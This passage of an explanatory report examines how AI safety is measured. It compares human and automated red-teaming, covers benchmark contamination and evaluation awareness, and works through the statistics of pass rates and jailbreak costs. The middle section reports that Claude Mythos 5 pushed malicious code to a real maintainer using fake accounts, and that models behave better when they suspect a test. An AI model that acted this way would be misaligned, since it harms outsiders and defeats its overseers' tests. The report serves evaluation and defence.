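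GPT-Red's fresh attacks succeeded less often than its stored ones, although it could adapt the fresh ones to GPT-5.6. The two sets were tested in different scenarios, and the stored set included attacks chosen because they had worked. The success rate for fresh attacks is also an average over attempts. A rate of 4% per attempt could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario in 25 and never in the rest, or that they succeed in every scenario after enough attempts.

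OpenAI built the attacker, the defender and most of the tests. It keeps GPT-Red private to stop criminals from using it, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. The company benefits if its attacker looks strong and its new model looks robust, and these results suggest both. Most importantly, the comparison didn't include new attacks by people on GPT-5.6.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

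A program can make thousands of attempts, most of which may be small variations on each other, while a person makes far fewer and thinks between them. Nasr and colleagues point out that a machine may need many more attempts than a person to find its first success and still take less time. Averaging success over all attempts can also make people look weak, because beginners and participants who repeatedly submit similar text lower the average.

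If scenarios are counted instead, when many people take part, they do better than the machine. Both sides tried 29 scenarios in that team's own competition. People collectively succeeded in all 29, and the automated search succeeded in 69%. Three people attempted all 29; the best succeeded in 75%, but the other two did worse than the search. The search ran once in each scenario, whereas hundreds of people could each try their own approach. With that many people, small individual chances of success add up, as they do over repeated tries.

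Machine attacks cost far less than human ones. Li and colleagues estimate that human testing costs several orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks of 2024. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which uses a DeepSeek model to generate attacks on agents, reports an average generation cost of no more than 10 cents per successful attack. The prizes in the 2025 competition came to about $4.60 per successful attack, not counting the organisers' work or the participants' time. The targets and the rules for success were different, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. But at these prices, a tester with a fixed budget can afford a far longer automated search, so giving both sides the same budget could produce a different winner from giving them the same number of attempts.

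Human and machine attackers also tend to receive different tasks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared red-teaming instructions for people with those for AI agents. Instructions for people were usually long, drew on their expertise in a particular field, and mostly concerned ordinary chat systems. Instructions for agents tended to cover harm in general, and the agents attacked many kinds of system through direct software access. If people find more medical failures, for example, the reason may be that only they were asked to look for them.

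A fairer experiment would give people and machines the same target, goals, access and number of turns, and limit both by money or time. It would then report the share of scenarios each side had broken at each level of money or time spent. Neither the 2024 study nor OpenAI's comparison did this.

### What each still finds

GPT-Red doesn't settle the question Li and colleagues raised about long conversations. Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on multi-turn attacks, image-based attacks and jailbreaks. The strongest human results from 2024 were multi-turn jailbreaks, while the strongest machine results from 2026 are prompt injections. The same model might resist nearly every planted instruction and still give way to a patient person in a chat, as the chatbots did in GAO's tests.

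People may also think of targets that nobody has given a machine. In the comparison on GPT-5.1, human designers had already chosen the scenarios and the harmful actions, and GPT-Red only had to find the wording. Wallace and colleagues accept that people might come up with situations or classes of attack that are new to GPT-Red. This is hard to measure with a fixed list. The first 500 successful attacks in *AutoRedClaw* covered all nine of its risk categories and all 12 of its strategies, but that doesn't show whether a system could find a strategy outside the list.

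Li and colleagues found that the automated attacks had more difficulty than people with some kinds of request, such as those for harassment or bullying. An automated pass rate could therefore mislead readers about which topics need attention, even where it is roughly right on average.

Machines find inputs that people would rarely write. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* notes that human testers often miss unnatural but very effective text, which search algorithms can find when they have access to a model's internals. Machines can also probe one target closely. In an experiment with an early version of GPT-Red and nine defending models, attacks that broke one model often failed on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

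Some machine attacks succeed only because of faults in the test. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the defending model had instructions never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the Chinese reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. As with other attacks guided by a judge's scores, people need to check the successes before counting them.

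Human and machine attackers also find some of the same attacks. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with a new class of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. People used the same idea in the 2025 competition, where it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the organisers identified, though that was only 4.3% across all models. The success rate of OpenAI's attacks of this kind reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1, but the tests were different, since the competition used planted text and OpenAI's figure is for direct injections. Even so, a machine can do better than people with a familiar idea if it can keep refining it against a particular model.

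## Tests that the model has trained on or recognises as tests

A model can do well on a safety test simply because the test is familiar. Its training data may have contained the test items or others from the same generator (contamination). The model may also recognise an artificial scenario as a test (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it otherwise would. Both usually raise the pass rate.

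### How generated tests get into training

Any published benchmark can end up among the web pages that developers collect for training. Developers can search for exact copies and delete them, but this won't catch different prompts from the same source. To train a model to refuse, developers need thousands of harmful requests, which they can get cheaply by asking a language model, often with much the same instructions that benchmark makers use. The test can then be easier than it looks even if no prompt appears in both sets, just as web-trained classifiers had been trained on the kinds of image damage in ImageNet-C but not on its pictures. Attacks kept out of training can be much harder to resist, as GPT-5.6's results showed.

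Guard models allow a fairly clean measurement of this advantage. A guard model is a classifier that decides whether to block a prompt before a chatbot answers it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trained one guard design separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three. The table gives F1 scores for spotting unsafe prompts, where 100 is perfect.

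| Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On each test, the guard trained on data from the same source beat the other two by about 6 to 15 points. Some of that advantage may be legitimate, because the datasets differ on what counts as unsafe and a guard has to learn the standard its users want. The advantage was at least 13 points on ToxicChat's real queries, so it isn't limited to generated text.

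### Guard models on newly written prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young wrote for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Young treats the 57-point gap as a sign of overfitting to public benchmarks and possibly of contamination.

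However, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that lets nearly everything through would do much better on the public set. Young's totals can be used to calculate how many of the harmful prompts each guard caught, but only as a range, because he doesn't report how the guards did on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
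|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three best guards caught a far smaller share of the new harmful prompts. A product that relied on Qwen3Guard alone would catch about a third of harmful prompts, down from about 90%. LlamaGuard-3-8B's catch rate hardly changed, and nearly all of its 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

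Young recommends Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as one of the models that generalise best, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But it misjudged about a third of the harmless prompts. A guard model that flagged prompts at random would show no drop at all, so a small drop is reassuring only if the guard was accurate to begin with.

The drop in the best guards may have causes other than contamination. Young's new prompts differ from the public ones in wording as well as age. They put harmful aims into professional settings, such as a security audit or a supplier's query, and he acknowledges that he may have favoured styles he expected to work. Wording clearly mattered among the public prompts too. Across all the guards, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on categories of plain requests from JailbreakBench and about 57% on jailbreaks collected from real users, although both had been public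 for some time. Some of the new prompts may also be invalid. One published example is the question of which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and most people would want a chatbot to answer it.

To isolate the effect of contamination, someone would have to write new prompts using the original method, as Recht and colleagues did with photographs. Young's study shows that a guard can score more than 50 points higher on public prompts than on unfamiliar ones, but not how much of that gap comes from familiar items and how much from easier wording.

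*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. A small detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on 200 prompts it had not seen. The paper attributes this to memorisation. But protectai-v2 detects prompt injections, and the unseen prompts came from JailbreakBench, whose harmful items are plain requests. The detector may have failed because the second test involved a different task.

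Contamination should raise a chatbot's own pass rate, since developers train models to refuse the harmful requests in their training data, but none of these experiments measured this effect.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model recognises a test is to ask it what is going on. The answer shows whether the model can tell a test from real use, but the question may itself suggest a test. Researchers can instead read the model's output, or the reasoning it writes before answering, and count how often it mentions the possibility of a test unprompted. Neither method tests whether recognising a test affects the score. To test that, researchers can alter the model's internal signals and see whether its behaviour changes.

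How often a model mentions being tested may not reflect how well it can detect tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested an early version in a range of artificial scenarios. The model commented on being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when AISI asked it to distinguish tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models.

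A little arithmetic limits how much awareness can inflate a score. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test items as tests and passes a share p₁ of those, but would have passed only a share p₀ if it had not recognised them. Its pass rate is then too high by

r · (p₁ − p₀)

Recognising test items can raise a model's score by at most r, the share of items it recognises. A model that recognises 13% of the items gains 13 percentage points only if it passes all of them and would otherwise have failed them all. However, r includes items the model recognises without saying so.

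Training seems to make models more likely to recognise tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research described work with OpenAI in which some of the training meant to make the o3 model behave better at least doubled its awareness of being tested. In another OpenAI model, this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of training.

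Contamination may be part of the cause. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found that one set of tests for Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled scenarios used in its training. The model voiced suspicion on 20% of those tests earlier in training and on 80% by the end of the later stages. A model can learn from training to recognise tests as well as to pass them.

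### What gives a generated scenario away

For its main behavioural tests of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used a model based on Claude Opus 4.1 to simulate the user and the environment in several hundred scenarios. A typical investigation had at least 60 messages. In about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 either refused because it suspected a test or mentioned that it might be in one.

Sonnet 4.5 often suspected a test for reasons that a person would share. In one scenario, the simulated user stated a strong opinion and then reversed it as soon as the model offered nuance, three times in a row. The model replied that people don't change their minds like that and that it was probably being tested. Other scenarios made misconduct suspiciously convenient, for example by giving an AI agent incriminating files and a maintenance window in which nobody would log their deletion. But the model also gave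 poor reasons, such as that it was working as an autonomous agent, which is common in real use.

Anthropic used a realism filter to make the scenarios more believable. A separate copy of Opus 4.1 checked each message for unnecessary hints of a test before it reached Sonnet 4.5, and could send it back with comments. The filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. These appear to be relative changes, so a low misbehaviour score would have risen by only about a twentieth of its value. Three quarters of the awareness remained, so the result shows the effect of removing the most obvious clues, not of eliminating awareness.

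### Suppressing the signals inside the model

Anthropic also looked for patterns in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that seemed to represent ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" or "this scenario is fictional". Several grew stronger on misconduct tests late in training. The researchers chose 14 such patterns and suppressed them one at a time while the model took tests, then checked whether it misbehaved more often.

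| Test | Voiced awareness, unaltered model | Misconduct, unaltered model | Misconduct with signals suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the pattern |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The pass rate on the first test was therefore 100% normally and 91% or 92% in the worst case. That drop of 8 or 9 points is small compared with the error of more than 80 points that the formula allowed for. Suppressing ten random patterns with the same strength produced no misconduct, so it is unlikely that the researchers had just damaged the model. In one case, the unaltered model had never mentioned a test but still behaved differently once they suppressed a pattern, so unvoiced awareness may matter too.

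The figure of 8–9% could be too high or too low. It is the highest of 14 results on only 100 prompts, so it may be partly due to chance. Suppressing the patterns could also have weakened some of the model's ethical restraint along with its suspicion, in which case the experiment overstates the effect of awareness. But suppression didn't always remove awareness completely, so the full effect could be larger.

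Some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement was real by this measure. Even with suppression, it misbehaved less on the first test than the older Sonnet 4 did without suppression (about 11%). On the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression and did worse than Sonnet 4 when some patterns were suppressed. The size of the error therefore depends on the test and can change during a model's training.

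The published figures for 2026 models mostly show how common awareness is, not how it affects the score. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. Failure First, another outside analysis of the card, lists a rate of about 29% for unvoiced awareness. If that is right, awareness could inflate a pass rate by almost 30 points on similar tests, although Sonnet 4.5's results suggest the real error would be much smaller.

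Awareness of being tested can also prevent a test from producing a usable score. According to Longterm Wiki, Apollo Research reported that this awareness was so strong in Opus 4.6 that they could not assess the model properly.

### The replay of the July incident

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve data from a simulated network but also had access to the real internet. UK AISI reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according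 to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had really mistaken them for characters, the incident would be little evidence of how it treats people it believes are real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They inserted up to 16 corrections into the notes that the model had written to itself just before submitting the code, which it relied on to continue the task. For example, the corrections stated that the account was older than the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. The researchers then let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could not reach anyone.

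After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 corrections, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Only an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, reducing the attacks to 3 in 25 runs.

This is good evidence that Mythos 5's misconduct was more than an honest mistake about who was real. It isn't conclusive, because the model said the maintainer was simulated more often as an attack went on, despite all 16 corrections. The model gave poor reasons for this belief when asked at the start: most of its answers cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, and 12% treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and advise testers against dismissing misconduct because a model described its surroundings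 as a simulation.

They also built a broader test of 100 generated scenarios and ran eight models on it, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 simulating the environment. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason given in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
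| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also raised the possibility much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 did so in 2% of its runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)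 reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

The experiment can't settle that disagreement, because awareness and good behaviour rose together across models that also differed in their training, and nobody changed one model's awareness while keeping everything else the same. If awareness did affect the newer models' behaviour, their pass rates of 99% to 100% are probably too high, but by an unknown amount. The zero for GPT-5.5 is doubtful for a different reason. The model mostly held back because the attack looked impractical, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

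A model's score can also fall if it takes its surroundings for a simulation, because it may attack expecting nobody to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it attacked more often than either of the older OpenAI models. Its 68% pass rate could therefore be lower than it would be on the real internet, though the attacks broke its instructions either way. Testers need to know whether a model thinks it is in a simulation or thinks its conduct is being tested, because the two beliefs can have opposite effects on its score.

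### Tests built from real usage

One remedy is to make invented scenarios more realistic, and another is to start from real conversations. OpenAI describes the second approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which uses recorded conversations with earlier models to test a new model and predict how often it will misbehave after release. Hand-picked test suites may be too narrow for this because they can leave out ordinary uses that would provoke a new kind of misconduct.

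OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations with its GPT-5 series of reasoning models and tracked 20 categories of bad behaviour, such as lying about tools or producing forbidden sexual content. It included only conversations from people who allow such use of their data, and removed identifying details first.

Tests based on real traffic seem much harder for models to recognise. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI's tests on production traffic in December 2025 found far lower rates of test awareness than its usual pre-release tests. They also exposed a fault in GPT-5.1 called "calculator hacking", which came from a training error. Some awareness remains even in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models working inside the company voiced the idea that they were in a simulation 0.76% of the time. A test based on real traffic should therefore aim for a similar rate rather than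 zero.

Real traffic is less suitable for measuring resistance to attack, because dangerous requests make up a small part of it. OpenAI accepts that traditional tests remain crucial for stress-testing and for rare, severe failures. Agents are also harder to test with real traffic, because a replayed task needs replies from tools, and invented replies could again reveal that it is a test. Recorded conversations also fix the user's messages in advance, so they have the same weakness as any static attack.

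## What a pass rate says about failures in use

A pass rate doesn't give the share of attackers who will fail, because attackers can try more than once. This is true even if the test has valid items, realistic attacks and an accurate judge, and the model doesn't recognise it as a test. A test also covers only a limited sample of attacks, so a model with a perfect score can still fail in use.

### One attempt and fifty

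Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the chance that a model fails on a single attempt. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons, a pass rate of 98.6%. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. For chemical weapons, this gives 13% after ten attempts, 51% after 50 and 94% after 200. For biological weapons, where the model's single-attempt failure rate was 2.9%, it gives 77% after 50 attempts.

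Attempts are rarely independent in practice. Some requests are much easier to get past a model than others, and repeating one the model always refuses achieves nothing. If the model always failed on 1.4% of requests and never on the rest, the chance of success on a randomly chosen request would still be 1.4% after 50 attempts. If a tenth of requests each had a 14% chance per attempt and the others had none, the chance after 50 attempts would be about 10%. The formula therefore gives the highest possible chance of success for a given average rate when someone repeats the same request. CAISI's repeated attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded much less often than the formula predicts.

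An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts have a higher chance of succeeding than the first. Developers can reduce the attacker's chances by suspending accounts. Beyer and colleagues note that a provider can more easily filter an attack that sends many very similar prompts.

Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In one set of Gray Swan's competition figures, covering 26 models, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, or 2.8%. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. The 4,508 participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, but only 1,179 (26%) succeeded at all. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages. Those who succeeded averaged 133 successes each, so the overall rate, as in the 2025 competition, doesn't describe a typical participant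 or a skilled one.

### What a perfect score rules out

If a model's true failure rate is p, it gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving for it gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n prompts in a random sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. A model with a failure rate above that bound would get a perfect score less than one time in 20.

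According to Beyer and colleagues, commonly used safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. A perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of 0.6% if the test has 500 prompts, and 3% if it has 100. A model with a 3% failure rate would have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 50 independent attempts. A model can therefore pass every prompt in a small test and still be vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

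### Zero successes in 720 runs

What a pass rate shows about failures in use depends on what counts as a separate test, as a test of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, illustrates. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this mode that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each with an indirect prompt injection, and ran each scenario ten times. An attack succeeded if the agent took an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data. No attack succeeded in any of the 720 runs against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

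If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario use the same injection, so they may all fail for the same reason. If the runs of a scenario always agree, there are really only 72 tests, and the bound is about 4%. Cases in between depend on the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would carry the same information:

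n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario.

| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Effective number of tests | Upper bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4% |

The zeros can't show which row is right, because runs that never succeed look the same whether or not they are correlated. Results for a weaker system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, could help. Running in the equivalent mode of Codex, it gave way in 42 of 720 runs (5.83%). The correlation would be high if those 42 runs came from five scenarios and low if each came from a different one. The 72 scenarios may also resemble one another, in which case even 4% is too low a bound.

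The test provides little evidence of what auto mode adds. Without permission checks, injections succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in an average of 0.09% of runs. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 runs. Even if auto mode had no effect, both successes would occur in the runs without it a quarter of the time. In more direct tests, auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers, and it missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Most of the resistance to injections therefore seems to come from the models.

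Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the results. Gray Swan found in its 2025 competition that such attacks seldom carry over to stronger models, so a low success rate against newer Claude models is unsurprising. This doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, since attacks tuned on a Claude model should, if anything, work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

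Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher later got a targeted attack past Opus 5 in auto mode in most of a small number of runs. This doesn't contradict the zero, because both bounds apply only to attacks like the 72 that Trajectory Labs sampled. More runs of the same scenarios would lower the bound without covering any new kind of attack. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made a similar point the day after Anthropic's announcement, when he described a kind of attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop and asked for more independent confirmation.

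He did accept that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action. In the study with paid testers, people stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. When the difference is this large, a comparison can justify choosing one safeguard over another without a precise failure rate for either.

### Chance, cost and balance

Gray Swan's per-attempt rate is one of three current ways to report robustness. The company keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it takes attacks from its public competitions. Its tests of chemical and biological safeguards cover 54 models and include both single messages and longer conversations. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of producing a failure for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. Readers can use these rates directly in the formula for repeated attempts,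 subject to the doubts about whether attempts are independent.

The research organisation FAR.AI instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. A language model wrote the 360 requests or adapted them from an existing set, and outside experts reviewed half of them.

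The team took 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidates. An experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more. Testing every candidate on every request would have been too expensive, so the team first tried each one on eight requests per area. Candidates that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72.

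| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost by area, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $102–$206; biological over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $307–$581; biological over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The estimated cost is the price of one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts needed to find and confirm a working jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also adjust for near-copies, using a form of effective sample size. Ten jailbreaks that share one technique give a random search fewer separate chances of success than ten unrelated ones, so the adjusted cost is higher.

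The $14,200 minimum comes from the rule of three. Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random candidates means up to about three in 1,000 could still work, and the team converted that limit into a cost. The minimum therefore depends on the size of the search and can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust. It also applies only to an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools. The team left out attacks that adapt to the model. It says these are more expensive but particularly effective against the most robust targets.

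The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed attacker. An attacker who skipped the quick first screening would pay an estimated $719 for a chemical jailbreak on Grok 4.5, rather than $102. Skill matters even more, since 77% of the expert's candidates were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

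The judge may have made some models look too robust. When people checked 600 answers, they found that it missed 24% of the successful attacks, and 33% in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would appear to work on only 67% of them, too few to count as universal. The miss rate may be lower for strong jailbreaks, because the team deliberately included many answers that the judge had passed among the 600. Still, the judge's misses could partly explain the lack of biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

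One advantage of a cost is that people can compare it with an attacker's resources. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), stresses in its title that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. An attacker who can choose among the four models would pick the cheapest to break, so Claude Fable 5's robustness does little to stop someone who can switch to Grok 4.5.

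Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the third measure, the Safety Index, on 1 December. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that applies common attack techniques, and it covers harms that almost everyone condemns. The score is an average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, since an attacker could do the same.

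Combining refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones into one score prevents a model that refuses everything from getting the top score, but readers can't convert the combined score into a failure rate. Suppose refusals had two-thirds of the weight. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92.7, and a model that refused 95% and answered 98% would score 96. The higher-scoring model would be more useful to most people, but it would help with five times as many harmful requests.

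### Whether the measures rank models alike

FAR.AI and Gray Swan both found OpenAI's models harder to break than Google's, but FAR.AI tested July's models and Gray Swan's newest reports cover November's. Their agreement is weak evidence that the two methods would rank the same models in the same order. The Safety Index could easily rank them differently, because a cautious model can lose points on harmless requests, which the other two measures don't count.

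The results of *aiXamine* (2026), a system for testing models through their public interfaces, show how much the ranking of models can change when only the attack changes. The table gives pass rates for six of the models tested. PAIR is an adaptive attack, and the other two columns give results for sets of non-adaptive jailbreaks.

| Model | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 96.0% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
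| GPT-5 | 75.0% | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 41.0% | 99.1% | 71.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 38.0% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Grok 4 | 23.0% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3 | 20.0% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

Grok 4 does better than GPT-5 on Cipher but far worse against PAIR. Across 13 models in the results, the ranking under PAIR correlates at 0.91 with the ranking under Jailbroken and at 0.66 with the ranking under Cipher. Models therefore rank fairly similarly under the three attacks, but the sizes of the gaps between them vary much more. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are four percentage points apart on Jailbroken and 55 apart under PAIR. *aiXamine* averages the three results into one score, which gives Grok 4 a respectable 73%, although an attacker using PAIR would succeed 77% of the time.

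### Small samples and unstable set-ups

Comparisons between models also need more data than most tests provide. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, even if nothing else varies. Some published evaluations have used only 40 or 50 prompts.

Confidence intervals are narrower at high pass rates, but the differences that matter are also smaller. An evaluation needs about 2,300 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between true failure rates of 1% and 2%. With 300 prompts per model, the expected counts are three failures for one model and six for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

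A larger test won't remove errors that come from the set-up. Beyer and colleagues ran Zou and colleagues' search algorithm on Llama 3.1 8B several times, changing details such as the numerical precision and the template that formats the conversation. A careful researcher might choose any of these set-ups. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and removing the system message lowered it to 47%. Two papers could therefore report pass rates 14 points apart for the same attack on the same model.

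The choice of judge can cause differences of similar size. Beyer and colleagues had both HarmBench's classifier and a small version of StrongREJECT's judge grade more than five million answers. The success rates calculated from the two judges' grades differed by as much as 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, so the choice of judge can also change how models rank.

Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty, using full datasets for the main results, and comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. Tests should sample several answers per prompt under realistic settings, because many studies take only the model's most likely answer. New studies should use more than one judge and have people check about 100 answers. They also recommend that dataset makers release new test items regularly, perhaps every quarter, to limit leakage into training data.

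Large tests can require a lot of computing power, because strong attacks can take hundreds of thousands of model computations per prompt. Fifty prompts are enough to show that an attack works nearly every time, so a small test can expose a serious weakness. Small tests are much less suitable for showing that a model has none, or for separating two models that both pass 98% of the time.

### From a failure rate to a number of failures

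Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found these problems to be widespread. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions, 89% use fixed data, and 68% test isolated single messages. Nearly all (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, but typically only in a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues advise benchmark makers to call their results observed frequencies rather than probabilities, because "probability" suggests the figure also holds outside the test.

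To estimate harm in use, they recommend combining the failure rate with data on how common the dangerous requests are. In its simplest form, the expected number of failures is

N · h · f

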